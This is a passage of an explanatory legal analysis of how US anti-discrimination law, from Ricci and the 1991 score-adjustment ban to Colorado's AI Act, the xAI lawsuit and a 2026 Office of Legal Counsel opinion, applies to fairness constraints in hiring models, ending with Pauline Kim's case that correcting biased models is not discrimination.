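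These ratios all fall well below four-fifths. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city's civil service board held five meetings. A rival test consultant told the board that other methods would produce smaller gaps, but he called the exams reasonably good and suggested certifying the list. The board split two to two, so the results were not certified and nobody was promoted.

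Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the test then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. The trial court ruled for the city, reasoning that everyone had taken the same test and the city had discarded everyone's results. An appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had "rejected the test results solely because the higher scoring candidates were white". The city's aim of avoiding a disparate-impact suit might excuse that decision, but the decision was still based on race. The firefighters argued that this aim could never be an excuse, or could be one only if the employer was actually violating disparate-impact law. The city argued that an honest belief that it was at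 risk of liability should be enough. The majority chose a standard between these, borrowed from constitutional cases. Before an employer intentionally discriminates to avoid disparate impact, it must have "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

A gap in pass rates, however large, is not by itself a strong basis for expecting liability, because an employer is liable only if its test is unrelated to the job or if it refuses an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. The majority found no real dispute that New Haven's exams were job-related, and it rejected all three alternatives the city proposed. Counting the oral exam for 70% would have put three Black candidates in contention, but nobody had shown that this weighting was equally valid. Grouping similar scores into bands after seeing the results would have unlawfully adjusted them by race. The third proposal,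 simulated job tasks, was supported only by a few remarks from the rival consultant.

Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, saw no conflict between the two doctrines. She would have let an employer drop a test if it had good cause to think the test would fail the business-necessity standard, and she thought New Haven had such cause. The test's 60/40 weighting came from a two-decade-old union contract, and the city had never asked whether other methods might better identify good officers. Nearby Bridgeport had given the oral exam more weight, and minority firefighters held a third of its lieutenant and captain posts. She also noted that the New Haven firefighters had no vested right to promotion and that the city had promoted nobody else ahead of them.

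An employer that applies a fairness constraint cannot make this last point, because it gives the displaced applicant's place to someone else. But the firefighters had a stronger case than that applicant in another respect. The majority stressed that the city had made their months of study and expense worthless, and people whose CVs a model scores have rarely prepared in that way.

The majority also wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers people of every race a fair opportunity. An employer could argue that it did this by training a model under a fairness constraint before anyone applied.

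Justice Scalia joined the majority opinion, but his concurrence supports the opposite conclusion. He argued that an employer who avoids an open quota but designs its hiring practices to reach the same result still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". He mainly criticized disparate-impact law itself. If the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, he reasoned, the government cannot require employers to do so either, and disparate-impact law often makes them decide on the basis of racial outcomes. He thought the law might survive as a way to uncover hidden intent, a reading that the Office of Legal Counsel adopted in 2026. The majority did not decide the constitutional question.

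### The ban on adjusting test scores

*Ricci* allows an employer to discriminate if its evidence of liability is strong enough. A narrower provision Congress added to Title VII in 1991 has no such exception. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), an employer selecting or referring applicants may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

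Congress was reacting to the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of basic cognitive, motor and numerical skills. About 30 state employment agencies used it to evaluate some 600,000 job applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. In 1981 the US Employment Service gave the states a new way to report the results, called within-group scoring. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989), an agency turned each applicant's raw results into scores for five families of jobs, then converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70. The agency referred people to employers in order of these percentiles, without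 telling the employers which group anyone belonged to.

Applicants could be misled too. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, describes a man named Holman who took the test in Virginia in 1989. He received a handout saying that a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49% of people nationwide, but the score compared him only with his own group.

The National Academies committee that reviewed the system shared some of these worries and doubted that the system was legal, but it recommended that some form of score adjustment continue. To explain why, it gave the example of 136 carpenters who had taken the test and been rated by their supervisors. Among the good carpenters, 85% of the white ones had passed but only 50% of the Black ones, so the test failed what Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity. Among those who passed, however, 38% of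 the Black carpenters and 13% of the white ones did poor work, so passing was a weaker sign of good work for a Black carpenter. The committee blamed the lost opportunities on imperfect prediction, which harms capable people with low scores in any group but harms more of them in the lower-scoring one. Congress banned such score adjustments two years later.

Separate cut-offs for different groups, which Hardt and colleagues proposed and Lipton and colleagues defended, can select exactly the same people as within-group scoring. Suppose the employer in the earlier example converts every score to a percentile within the applicant's own group and hires the top 10%. It hires 60 people from A and 40 from B. The employer would hire the same 100 people if it kept the original scores but raised the cut-off for A and lowered it for B until it selected 10% of each group. The 1991 ban explicitly covers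 both adjusting scores and using different cut-offs.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), a law review article, cites *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), in which the Fifth Circuit applied the ban to a similar practice. The court held that a city had used different cut-offs when it separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. The article also cites a casebook according to which an employer breaks the ban by validating a test differently for different races. If that is right, the ban could stop an employer from interpreting the same test result differently for each race, even when doing so would make its predictions more accurate.

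The ban applies only if a model's output is an "employment related test", which the Act does not define. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), an opinion on the state's own hiring programme, defined a test as a device for measuring a person's characteristics, potential or accomplishments. Under that definition, a score that estimates how well someone would do a job looks very much like a test. The opinion also counted interviews as tests if they measured candidates' relative qualifications. It noted that an earlier bill had covered only a "written employment test" and that Congress dropped the word "written", which also supports the critics' case.

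Other parts of the opinion help employers. According to the opinion, "test" is much narrower than "selection procedure", the term JD Supra used in reporting the EEOC's 2023 guidance on algorithmic hiring tools. The opinion also concludes that Congress mainly wanted to stop agencies from changing scores, and did not necessarily mean to control how employers used accurate ones. Wisconsin could therefore keep adding up to three women, or up to three members of a specified racial group, to its interview list, even though others had scored higher. The added candidates had all passed the exam, and their scores stayed the same. The opinion also cites a memorandum by Representative Edwards, who chaired the subcommittee that examined the House bill. He wrote that the Act does not prohibit efforts to make a test job-related by ensuring that it treats all applicants equally.

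The answer probably depends on what the model scores. An online assessment or a scored video interview measures something the applicant does for the employer, so it would be hard to argue that it isn't a test. A model that ranks people by schooling and work history is less clear-cut, since the applicant has answered no questions and performed no task. Even if a court decided that such a ranking was not a test, separate cut-offs by race would still be subject to Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment. The 1991 ban covers only employment, so critics of a lender or a university have to rely on other laws.

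### Harvard, Ohio and Bergenfield

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) gave critics an account of how a preference harms the people who don't receive it. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina under strict scrutiny, which requires a racial classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court rejected the universities' claim that race only ever counted in an applicant's favour. It reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others, and that race must count against members of a group if more of them would get in if race were not considered.

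Computer scientists identify displaced applicants by the same comparison. But the Court was interpreting the Constitution and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organizations that receive federal money. It did not decide what Title VII allows employers to do.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) concerned Title VII. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had given a lesbian the promotion Ames wanted, then demoted Ames and given her old post to a gay man. Because Ames belonged to a majority group, the appeals court required extra evidence that her employer was the unusual one that discriminates against majorities. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It did not decide whether she had suffered discrimination, which she must still prove like any other plaintiff.

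A federal appeals court soon extended *Ames* to state law. Christopher Massey, a white deputy police chief in Bergenfield, New Jersey, lost a promotion in 2019 to Mustafa Rabboh, an Arab Muslim captain. The council members who chose Rabboh admitted that they had considered his race and religion, and one testified that Rabboh would be a better chief partly because "he's a minority". The mayor thought Massey's CV was "overwhelmingly better". Bove (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, predicted that New Jersey's highest court would follow *Ames* and sent the case to trial.

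The court's discussion of the council's reasons matters most for fairness constraints. Bove wrote that an appeal to diversity alone is not a lawful reason for choosing one candidate over another. A government that uses racial classifications to correct an imbalance must also show that earlier intentional discrimination caused the imbalance. A public employer therefore could not defend a race-based constraint just by saying it wanted a workforce that resembled the town. However, Massey sued under New Jersey law and the Constitution, not Title VII. The court also did not find that he had suffered discrimination, and it left a jury free to decide that the council's public remarks about diversity were innocent.

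Bloomberg Government's *White Philadelphia Police Officers Sue City Over DEI Policies* (2026) reports another such claim, a proposed class action by five officers against the "Rule of Five", a promotion policy meant to put more women and minorities in supervisory posts.

In all the decisions described here, the plaintiffs challenged choices made by people, not algorithms. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* holds that the law applies equally when the decision-maker uses machine learning. But a court would still have to work out by analogy which stage of building and using a model corresponds to designing an exam and which corresponds to throwing out its results.

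### What a displaced applicant would have to prove

Suppose that A and B are racial groups and the employer reaches demographic parity by using a separate cut-off for each group. An applicant ranks 70th in group A. With a common cut-off, the employer would have accepted the top 80 members of A, but under parity it accepts only the top 60, so it turns the applicant away.

The applicant would have to show that they were qualified for the job, did not get it, and were rejected because of race. The two cut-offs are direct evidence of the last point, so the applicant would not have to rely on proving that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. If the score came from a test, the 1991 ban also forbids the two cut-offs.

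Most rejected members of A would get little from such a suit. Under parity, the employer rejects 540 of them, and it would have rejected 520 of those under the common cut-off too. Another of the 1991 amendments lets a plaintiff establish a violation by showing that race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors contributed. But if the employer proves that it would have rejected that person anyway, a court cannot award damages or order it to hire them. Only the 20 people ranked 61st to 80th could avoid that limit, and they would need the employer's full list of scores to show that they held those ranks.

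The employer might answer that it was trying to avoid a disparate-impact suit by members of B. The common cut-off selects B at only 37.5% of A's rate, a wider gap than most in New Haven, but a gap alone is not enough under *Ricci*. Because the score predicts performance, the employer would also need strong evidence of an equally valid alternative. The example seems to include one, because it assumes that every rule produces 90 good recruits. But the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat banding as an alternative in New Haven because the 1991 ban would have made it illegal, and separate cut-offs for a test would fail for the same reason. The employer's other main defence would be that it was following a lawful affirmative-action plan like those the Court upheld in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987).

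The applicant's case is harder to prove if the employer built the constraint into training, because everyone then faces one formula and one cut-off, and the employer has not altered anybody's score. The applicant would have to prove why the employer chose that model, perhaps from emails or from a specification that set a target for each race. *Ricci* helps the applicant, because New Haven also treated every candidate alike when it discarded the results, and it still lost. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, regarding even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The employer would reply that it had only designed a fair procedure in advance, as *Ricci* permits. That reply would be much weaker if the employer had first run an unconstrained model, seen who would get the jobs and then replaced the model.

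The applicant would also have trouble proving that they lost the job because of the constraint. If the employer used separate cut-offs, its own scores would show who lost a place. If it trained only the constrained model, there may be no unconstrained list for comparison, and an expert witness would have to build a model to produce one. Two experts could reasonably build different models and name different people as displaced. Some of those people might not belong to A, since Lipton and colleagues found that a constraint meant to help women caused several women to be rejected.

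Equal opportunity is a milder constraint and displaces only five members of A, but each of the five could sue on the same grounds as the 20 whom parity displaces. The 1991 ban does not exempt small adjustments, and Title VII protects "any individual".

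## The US government's case against algorithmic fairness rules, 2025 to 2026

A displaced applicant who sues has to prove a case against one employer over one model. Since 2025 the federal government has made a broader version of the same complaint, arguing that laws against disparate impact push employers and software companies to treat people differently by race or sex, and that the laws are therefore unlawful.

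### Two executive orders

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Justice Department later quoted the order's objection that this liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. That overstates the doctrine in employment law, where an employer can defend itself by justifying the practice that produced the gap.

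How much the order could change depended on whether disparate impact came from a statute or from agency regulations. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money, and Congress never wrote disparate impact into it. Agencies had added it through their own regulations, so the Justice Department could rescind the relevant parts of its rules in December 2025. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the administration needed a new reading of that statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel supplied in June 2026.

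Executive Order 14365 was issued in December 2025, after attempts to override state AI laws through Congress had failed. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's note *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The order singled out Colorado's law on the ground that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups.

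The December order added a complaint about accuracy to the April order's complaint about unequal treatment. It was based on the assumption that a model's answers are true until somebody adjusts them for fairness. Officials have since tended to treat the two complaints as one, although they don't always apply to the same conduct.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive law on AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and education. Developers of these systems and the organisations that used them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or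 reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers also had to adopt risk-management policies and write impact assessments. Each violation could cost $20,000, and only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours an individual or group because of a protected attribute. This definition covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and it protected every race and both sexes. But the statute exempted systems used solely to expand an applicant, customer or participant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

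The exemption is narrower than it may look, because expanding a pool is different from choosing people out of it. An employer that used an AI tool to find more women and invite them to apply would easily fit the wording. In the earlier example, the employer already has 1,000 applicants for 100 places, so lowering the cut-off for group B changes who gets the jobs but not the size of the pool. The reference to customers is less clear, since a bank arguably expands its customer pool whenever it approves more loans.

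Polis had doubts about the law from the start. In a statement quoted in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), he said that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". The legislature later postponed the law's effective date to June 30, 2026.

### xAI and the Justice Department sue

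xAI, the company that develops the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Five of its six claims concerned free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness. The sixth was that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

On that claim, xAI argued that Colorado had banned differential treatment in general and then permitted the kind it favored. A state that distinguishes between people by race has to satisfy strict scrutiny. xAI said Colorado could not, because its legislature had made no findings about specific past discrimination, and the Supreme Court has held that remedying discrimination by society at large is not a compelling interest. The exemption also covered every protected attribute in almost every area of life and had no end point.

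xAI claimed that the law left it with a bad choice. It could keep Grok as it was, pay for compliance and risk liability for any disparate impact. Or it could build a system solely to increase diversity and be exempt. The second option was hardly open to it. By xAI's own account, people use Grok to draft emails, analyse business data and summarise medical literature, so expanding an applicant pool could not be its sole purpose. The opening pages of the complaint also describe the exemption as covering discrimination intended to increase diversity, leaving out the words about expanding a pool. xAI was on firmer ground when it complained of vagueness. It asked whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century, and the statute gave no answer.

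xAI also warned that developers trying to comply with Colorado's law might "overcorrect" and cause the discrimination it was meant to prevent, because they couldn't tell when they had rebalanced a model enough. Žliobaitė and colleagues raised the same worry in 2011 and offered a formula for how much of a gap to close, whereas Colorado's statute relied on the word "unlawful".

On April 24 the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed the same day. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the government can join an equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The government's own complaint has one count about discrimination that Colorado "compelled" and another about discrimination that Colorado "authorized". In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that Colorado required AI companies to prevent unintentional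 disparate impact and exempted some discrimination designed to advance diversity.

The argument about compulsion is broader, since it would apply even to a law with no exemption. The department reasoned, in a passage reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that deployers had to monitor their systems' results and correct them before any court had found anything unlawful. Because some disparities were inevitable, it argued, deployers afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, and "demographic calibration" would become the standard for compliance.

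This is a prediction about how companies would behave. The statute required reasonable care and did not mention equal selection rates, so a deployer could have tried to comply by checking that its model's inputs were relevant to the job. But equal rates are easy to measure, while showing that a disparity is justified can be slow and expensive, so a cautious company might well have aimed for equal rates. Colorado never enforced the law, so there is no record to show how companies would have responded.

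Paragraph 51 of the department's complaint illustrates the argument with a hiring example in which white applicants fare worse at first. In the 1,000-person example, they would be group B, selected at a rate of 5%, compared with 13.3% for everyone else. An employer that switched to demographic parity would then move 20 places from applicants of other races to white applicants. This is the opposite of what people usually mean by reverse discrimination, but it is consistent with the department's principle that adjusting results by race wrongs anyone who loses by it, whatever their race.

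The example also weakens some of the department's rhetoric. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology" are illegal. A duty that would protect white applicants from a biased model is hard to describe that way. Her charge better fits the exemption, which concerned only diversity and historical discrimination. The statute covered only "unlawful" differences, so whether Colorado would have required any adjustment in the department's example depends on whether the employer could justify the original gap.

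### The pause and the replacement law

Colorado did not defend the law in court. All three parties asked the judge to pause the case on the day the federal government joined it. In their motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), they said that the legislature might soon amend or replace the law and that the attorney general did not intend to enforce it until he had finished making rules. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27, mainly because a pause would save everyone the cost of litigating. He did not consider whether the law was constitutional.

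Under his order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Its wording does not limit the protection to xAI, though Jenner & Block describes the order as a pause on enforcement against that company.

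On May 14 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals and replaces the 2024 law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management policies and the impact assessments. Instead, an organisation that lets an automated system materially influence an important decision must tell people so beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. That person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider, as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the system.

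The new law is therefore mostly about procedure. A displaced applicant of any race could use it, but it would give them little of what they need to prove discrimination. They could correct an error in their employment history but not the score, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists no right to see how a model without fairness constraints would have ranked them. People who believe that an algorithm discriminated against them still have to sue under existing law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act creates no new private right to sue but governs how courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer in such cases.

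The repeal also removed the provisions that the federal complaint attacked. A duty to explain a rejection doesn't pressure anyone to equalise selection rates, so if xAI continues, it will probably have to amend or drop its equal-protection claim. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that xAI's motion was due by June 11, but under the judge's order the 28 days run from the adoption of rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets a deadline of January 1, 2027 for those rules.

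The state held a hearing on the draft rules on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of any obligations under them. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on January 1. By mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the lawsuit as open, with no motion for an injunction and no ruling on the merits. The latest entry, from October 2, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

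### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

The administration made its fullest legal argument in a June 9, 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. In response to a question from Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, the office concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the commission interprets them.

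Its reasoning resembles the case against Colorado. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit will change its hiring methods to improve the racial results. It regards this as intentional discrimination against the people who are "balanced down", even if the new method is neutral on its face. Like Justice Scalia in *Ricci*, it concludes that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government to practice itself.

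In the earlier example, group A is balanced down when its share of the places falls from 80 to 60. In the office's view, it makes no difference whether the employer used separate cut-offs or trained a single formula under a fairness constraint, as long as it meant to change the racial balance. This leaves employers little of the freedom the *Ricci* majority gave them to design a fair test in advance.

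The legal authority for this step is weak. The office cites a passage about government decisions in which race played a role, from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case about voting districts. It also cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. Neither establishes that a private employer discriminates when it chooses a neutral hiring method because that method narrows a gap between groups.

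Having found a constitutional problem, the office did not declare the statute void. It adopted Scalia's idea of disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, and set three limits to keep it to that role:

1. **A low bar for business necessity.** An employer needs to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be job-related. Only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can lead to liability.
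2. **Strict proof of cause.** The person complaining must identify a particular practice and show that it caused the gap, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
3. **An equally good alternative.** The person complaining must prove that another practice would narrow the gap and serve the employer just as well, with cost taken into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

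The first limit is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court struck down a high-school requirement and an intelligence test, both much like items on the office's list. The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race. That may explain the result, but the Court wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

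These limits would make it very hard for members of group B to challenge the common cut-off. The employer's score predicts performance, so it would easily pass the first test. The members of B would then have to produce a better model and prove that it was equally effective. Even if their model was just as accurate on past data, the employer could argue that switching would be costly or that the new model might perform worse in future. As long as that was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

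Two parts of the opinion are also in tension. Under the third limit, an employer's refusal of an equally good alternative is a sign of discriminatory intent. But an employer that accepts the alternative because it narrows a racial gap appears to be altering the racial balance on purpose, which the office condemns. An employer could avoid this conflict by finding another reason to switch, such as lower cost. The opinion has no guidance for cases where the two practices are otherwise identical.

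The office supports its view that disparate-impact law also protects majority groups by quoting *Griggs*, where the Court wrote that Title VII forbids discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". It also argues that a rule protecting only minority racial groups would fail strict scrutiny. Its view would help white applicants in the situation described in paragraph 51, where a model selects them at a lower rate, but it would do little for a typical displaced applicant. Under demographic parity, groups A and B both have a selection rate of 10%, so members of A can't show a disparate impact on their group and would have to show disparate treatment instead.

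### The former officials' reply

On July 1 a group of former equal-employment officials, including the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. They called the opinion "legally flawed", according to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

The office calls Title VII's prohibitions motive-based, but the former officials first point out that since 1964 the law has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. That wording doesn't settle the matter, because the same provision says the deprivation must be "because of" a person's race or other protected attribute. The 1991 amendment is better evidence for them. It requires an employer to show that its practice is "consistent with business necessity", and it is a stretch to read "necessity" as merely helpful or convenient. The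 office took much of its more lenient standard from a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing, which interpreted a different statute.

The former officials also criticise the office's choice of precedents. No other justice joined Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, and the majority had already settled the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact with its "strong basis in evidence" standard. The former officials also say that *Callais* was about the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts and has no bearing on hiring. Their argument is a strong account of what the Supreme Court has decided but a weaker prediction of what it will decide, because the *Ricci* majority expressly left open whether its standard would satisfy the Constitution.

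They also object that the office offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers into race-based decisions. The office has the example of New Haven, but one city's decision is little evidence of how often this happens.

The former officials also describe disparate-impact law as "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. They warn that the office's presumption could let employers use AI screening tools without testing whether the scores relate to the job. This matters because someone rejected by a model can seldom see how it works, and a gap between groups may be the first sign that something is wrong with it.

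By convention, federal agencies treat the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as controlling, so this one should determine what the EEOC and the Justice Department do. It does not bind the courts or private plaintiffs, and Husch Blackwell points out that state agencies can still enforce their own laws. An employer that stops checking its hiring model for disparate impact therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement but may still lose in court. If it adjusts the model to narrow a gap between groups, the federal government may now treat the adjustment as discrimination.

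### What the agencies have done

On June 30, three weeks after the opinion, the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and a related section of its compliance manual. The guidelines had told employers they could consider race and sex to remedy discrimination or to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs, if the plan was temporary and flexible and did not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests. The Office of Legal Counsel had objected that the guidelines had no stopping point and allowed this without proof that the employer had broken the law.

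The vote leaves in place *Weber* and *Johnson*, the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans, but it makes new plans riskier. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the commission's written interpretations, and an employer that adopts a plan now can no longer rely on these. The office suggested that both decisions may be out of date, but Husch Blackwell notes that only the Supreme Court can overrule them.

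The commission also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The office objected to them partly because of the work they require. An employer whose test produces a gap has to document the test's validity, and one accepted method of doing so has 34 "essential" requirements. Rescinding the guidelines would spare employers much of that work, but it would also remove a familiar standard they could cite in their defence when rejected applicants of any race challenge a test.

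The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has made the same argument about lending. In November 2025, it proposed a rule interpreting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Under that interpretation, the act would not require a lender whose model approves one group far less often to look for a less discriminatory model. Mortgage lenders would still have to consider the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

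The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, addressed the other complaint, about accuracy. Executive Order 14365 had required it to explain when state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. In July 2026 it published a proposal that would treat undisclosed adjustment of a model's outputs as deceptive. Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, but the proposal still mentions the ban, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

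Concealed adjustments can mislead people, as the within-group scoring of job tests did in the 1980s. But a rule against concealment would not stop a vendor from training its model under a fairness constraint if it openly told employers it had done so. It is also unclear what makes the model's original output truthful. An estimate that someone has a 60% chance of doing a job well is a prediction from past records, and an adjustment that corrects errors in those records could make the estimate more accurate.

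The deception theory also fits badly with the discrimination theory, because a company that chose its method to avoid one of the government's complaints would make itself more vulnerable to the other. If an employer uses separate cut-offs for different races, every applicant keeps their original score, so nobody has falsified an output. But this method is the most exposed to a claim of disparate treatment. Training a model under a fairness constraint changes the scores, but it lets the employer apply one formula and one cut-off to everyone.

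## The case that correcting a biased model is not discrimination

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many ways of correcting a biased model discriminate against nobody. The federal government and some of its opponents assume that such corrections do discriminate. Kim criticises scholars who defend fairness measures as lawful affirmative action, because an employer needs that defence only if it has discriminated.

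The order of these questions matters in court. An employer that has merely removed a source of bias from its model would have no affirmative-action plan to defend, so it would not have to meet the conditions that *Weber* and *Johnson* set for such plans.

### No correct version

Kim begins with how people build models. A computer can't follow the instruction "pick good employees", so somebody must decide whether a good employee is one who sells the most, stays the longest or gets on well with colleagues. The builders then choose which records to use, how to fill the gaps in them, which facts about applicants to include and what type of model to train. An applicant's result also depends partly on chance, because it can change if the model is trained on a different random sample of the same records, or if one other person's record is added or removed.

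Kim concludes that no single version of a model is the correct one, so revising a model to reduce bias does not depart from a correct version. An applicant who did well under an early version has no more right to it than to any other the builders might have produced. She finds the same idea in employment law. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man complained that his employer had advertised a post nationally to attract a diverse field and then hired a woman. The Eighth Circuit held that having to compete against a larger pool of qualified applicants is not a harm the law recognises.

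Her last step concerns obstacles that nobody can justify. Suppose supervisors gave Black employees worse ratings than equally productive colleagues. A model trained on those ratings will tend to mark down Black applicants. Deleting the ratings reduces some white applicants' chances, but it only removes an advantage they should never have had. The employer hasn't favored anyone, because everyone now faces the same, better test.

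This last step is persuasive even without the others. If a builder can point to an error in the data, it hardly matters how many other models were possible. When nobody can find an error and the only objection to a model is that it selects one group less often, the argument depends more on the claim that no model is correct.

### Where Kim draws the line

Kim does not defend every correction. She asks when and how the builders use race, and sorts their methods roughly as follows.

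| What the builders do | Is it discrimination? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discard biased ratings, or collect more records on a group the data neglect | No | This repairs the evidence and decides nobody's case by race |
| Change what the model predicts | No | Builders must choose some target, and one target may be less biased than another |
| Drop a feature that widens the gap and has little justification | Probably not | People who design fair procedures without algorithms make similar choices |
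| Let software remove features or adjust the model until the gap is small enough | Uncertain | Much depends on whether they have reasons other than the numbers |
| Give the model each applicant's race, so that other facts can count differently for different groups | Uncertain, but often defensible | The effects vary within each group and aim at no fixed proportion |
| Adjust scores or select fixed percentages to reach demographic parity | Probably | This resembles a quota |

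Her example of a better target comes from health care. Hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra help, and it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients tended to use less care than equally ill white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When researchers made the algorithm predict chronic illness instead, it was about as accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially.

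She argues for sometimes letting a model use race because of a different problem. Unstable housing might predict reoffending well for white defendants but poorly for Black ones. A model without data on race has to give housing the same weight for both groups, and so overstates the risk for some Black defendants.

Kim puts constraints that builders apply during training, like Zafar and colleagues', in the uncertain middle of the list. Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach are more confident about such methods. Kim says they consider it "just right" to use race while training a model but not while making decisions, because the builders can then correct the model without deciding anyone's case by race.

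Kim accepts this only as a first approximation. Someone who wanted to exclude a racial group could use race in training to find close substitutes for it, and that would be disparate treatment even if the finished model did not take race as an input. Well-meant uses of race in training can also work through such substitutes, as Lipton and colleagues' example of short-haired women shows. Settling the question therefore requires asking why the builders used race, as well as when.

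### Equally accurate models

Computer scientists call it model multiplicity when many models can do one task equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, including Kim, 2024) counts two models as equal if their performance on test data differs by less than a small amount that suits the task. Such models exist because the same number of errors can fall on different people. If a model is right about eight people out of ten, its two mistakes could fall on any of 45 pairs of people. Some of those pairs belong to a single group, and others are split between groups.

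Suppose the employer in the 1,000-person example trains an alternative model that gives less weight to schooling and more to work history. Like the original, it produces 90 good recruits, but it selects 70 people from A and 30 from B instead of 80 and 20. This raises B's selection rate from 37.5% to 64% of A's, which makes the alternative less discriminatory under disparate-impact law.

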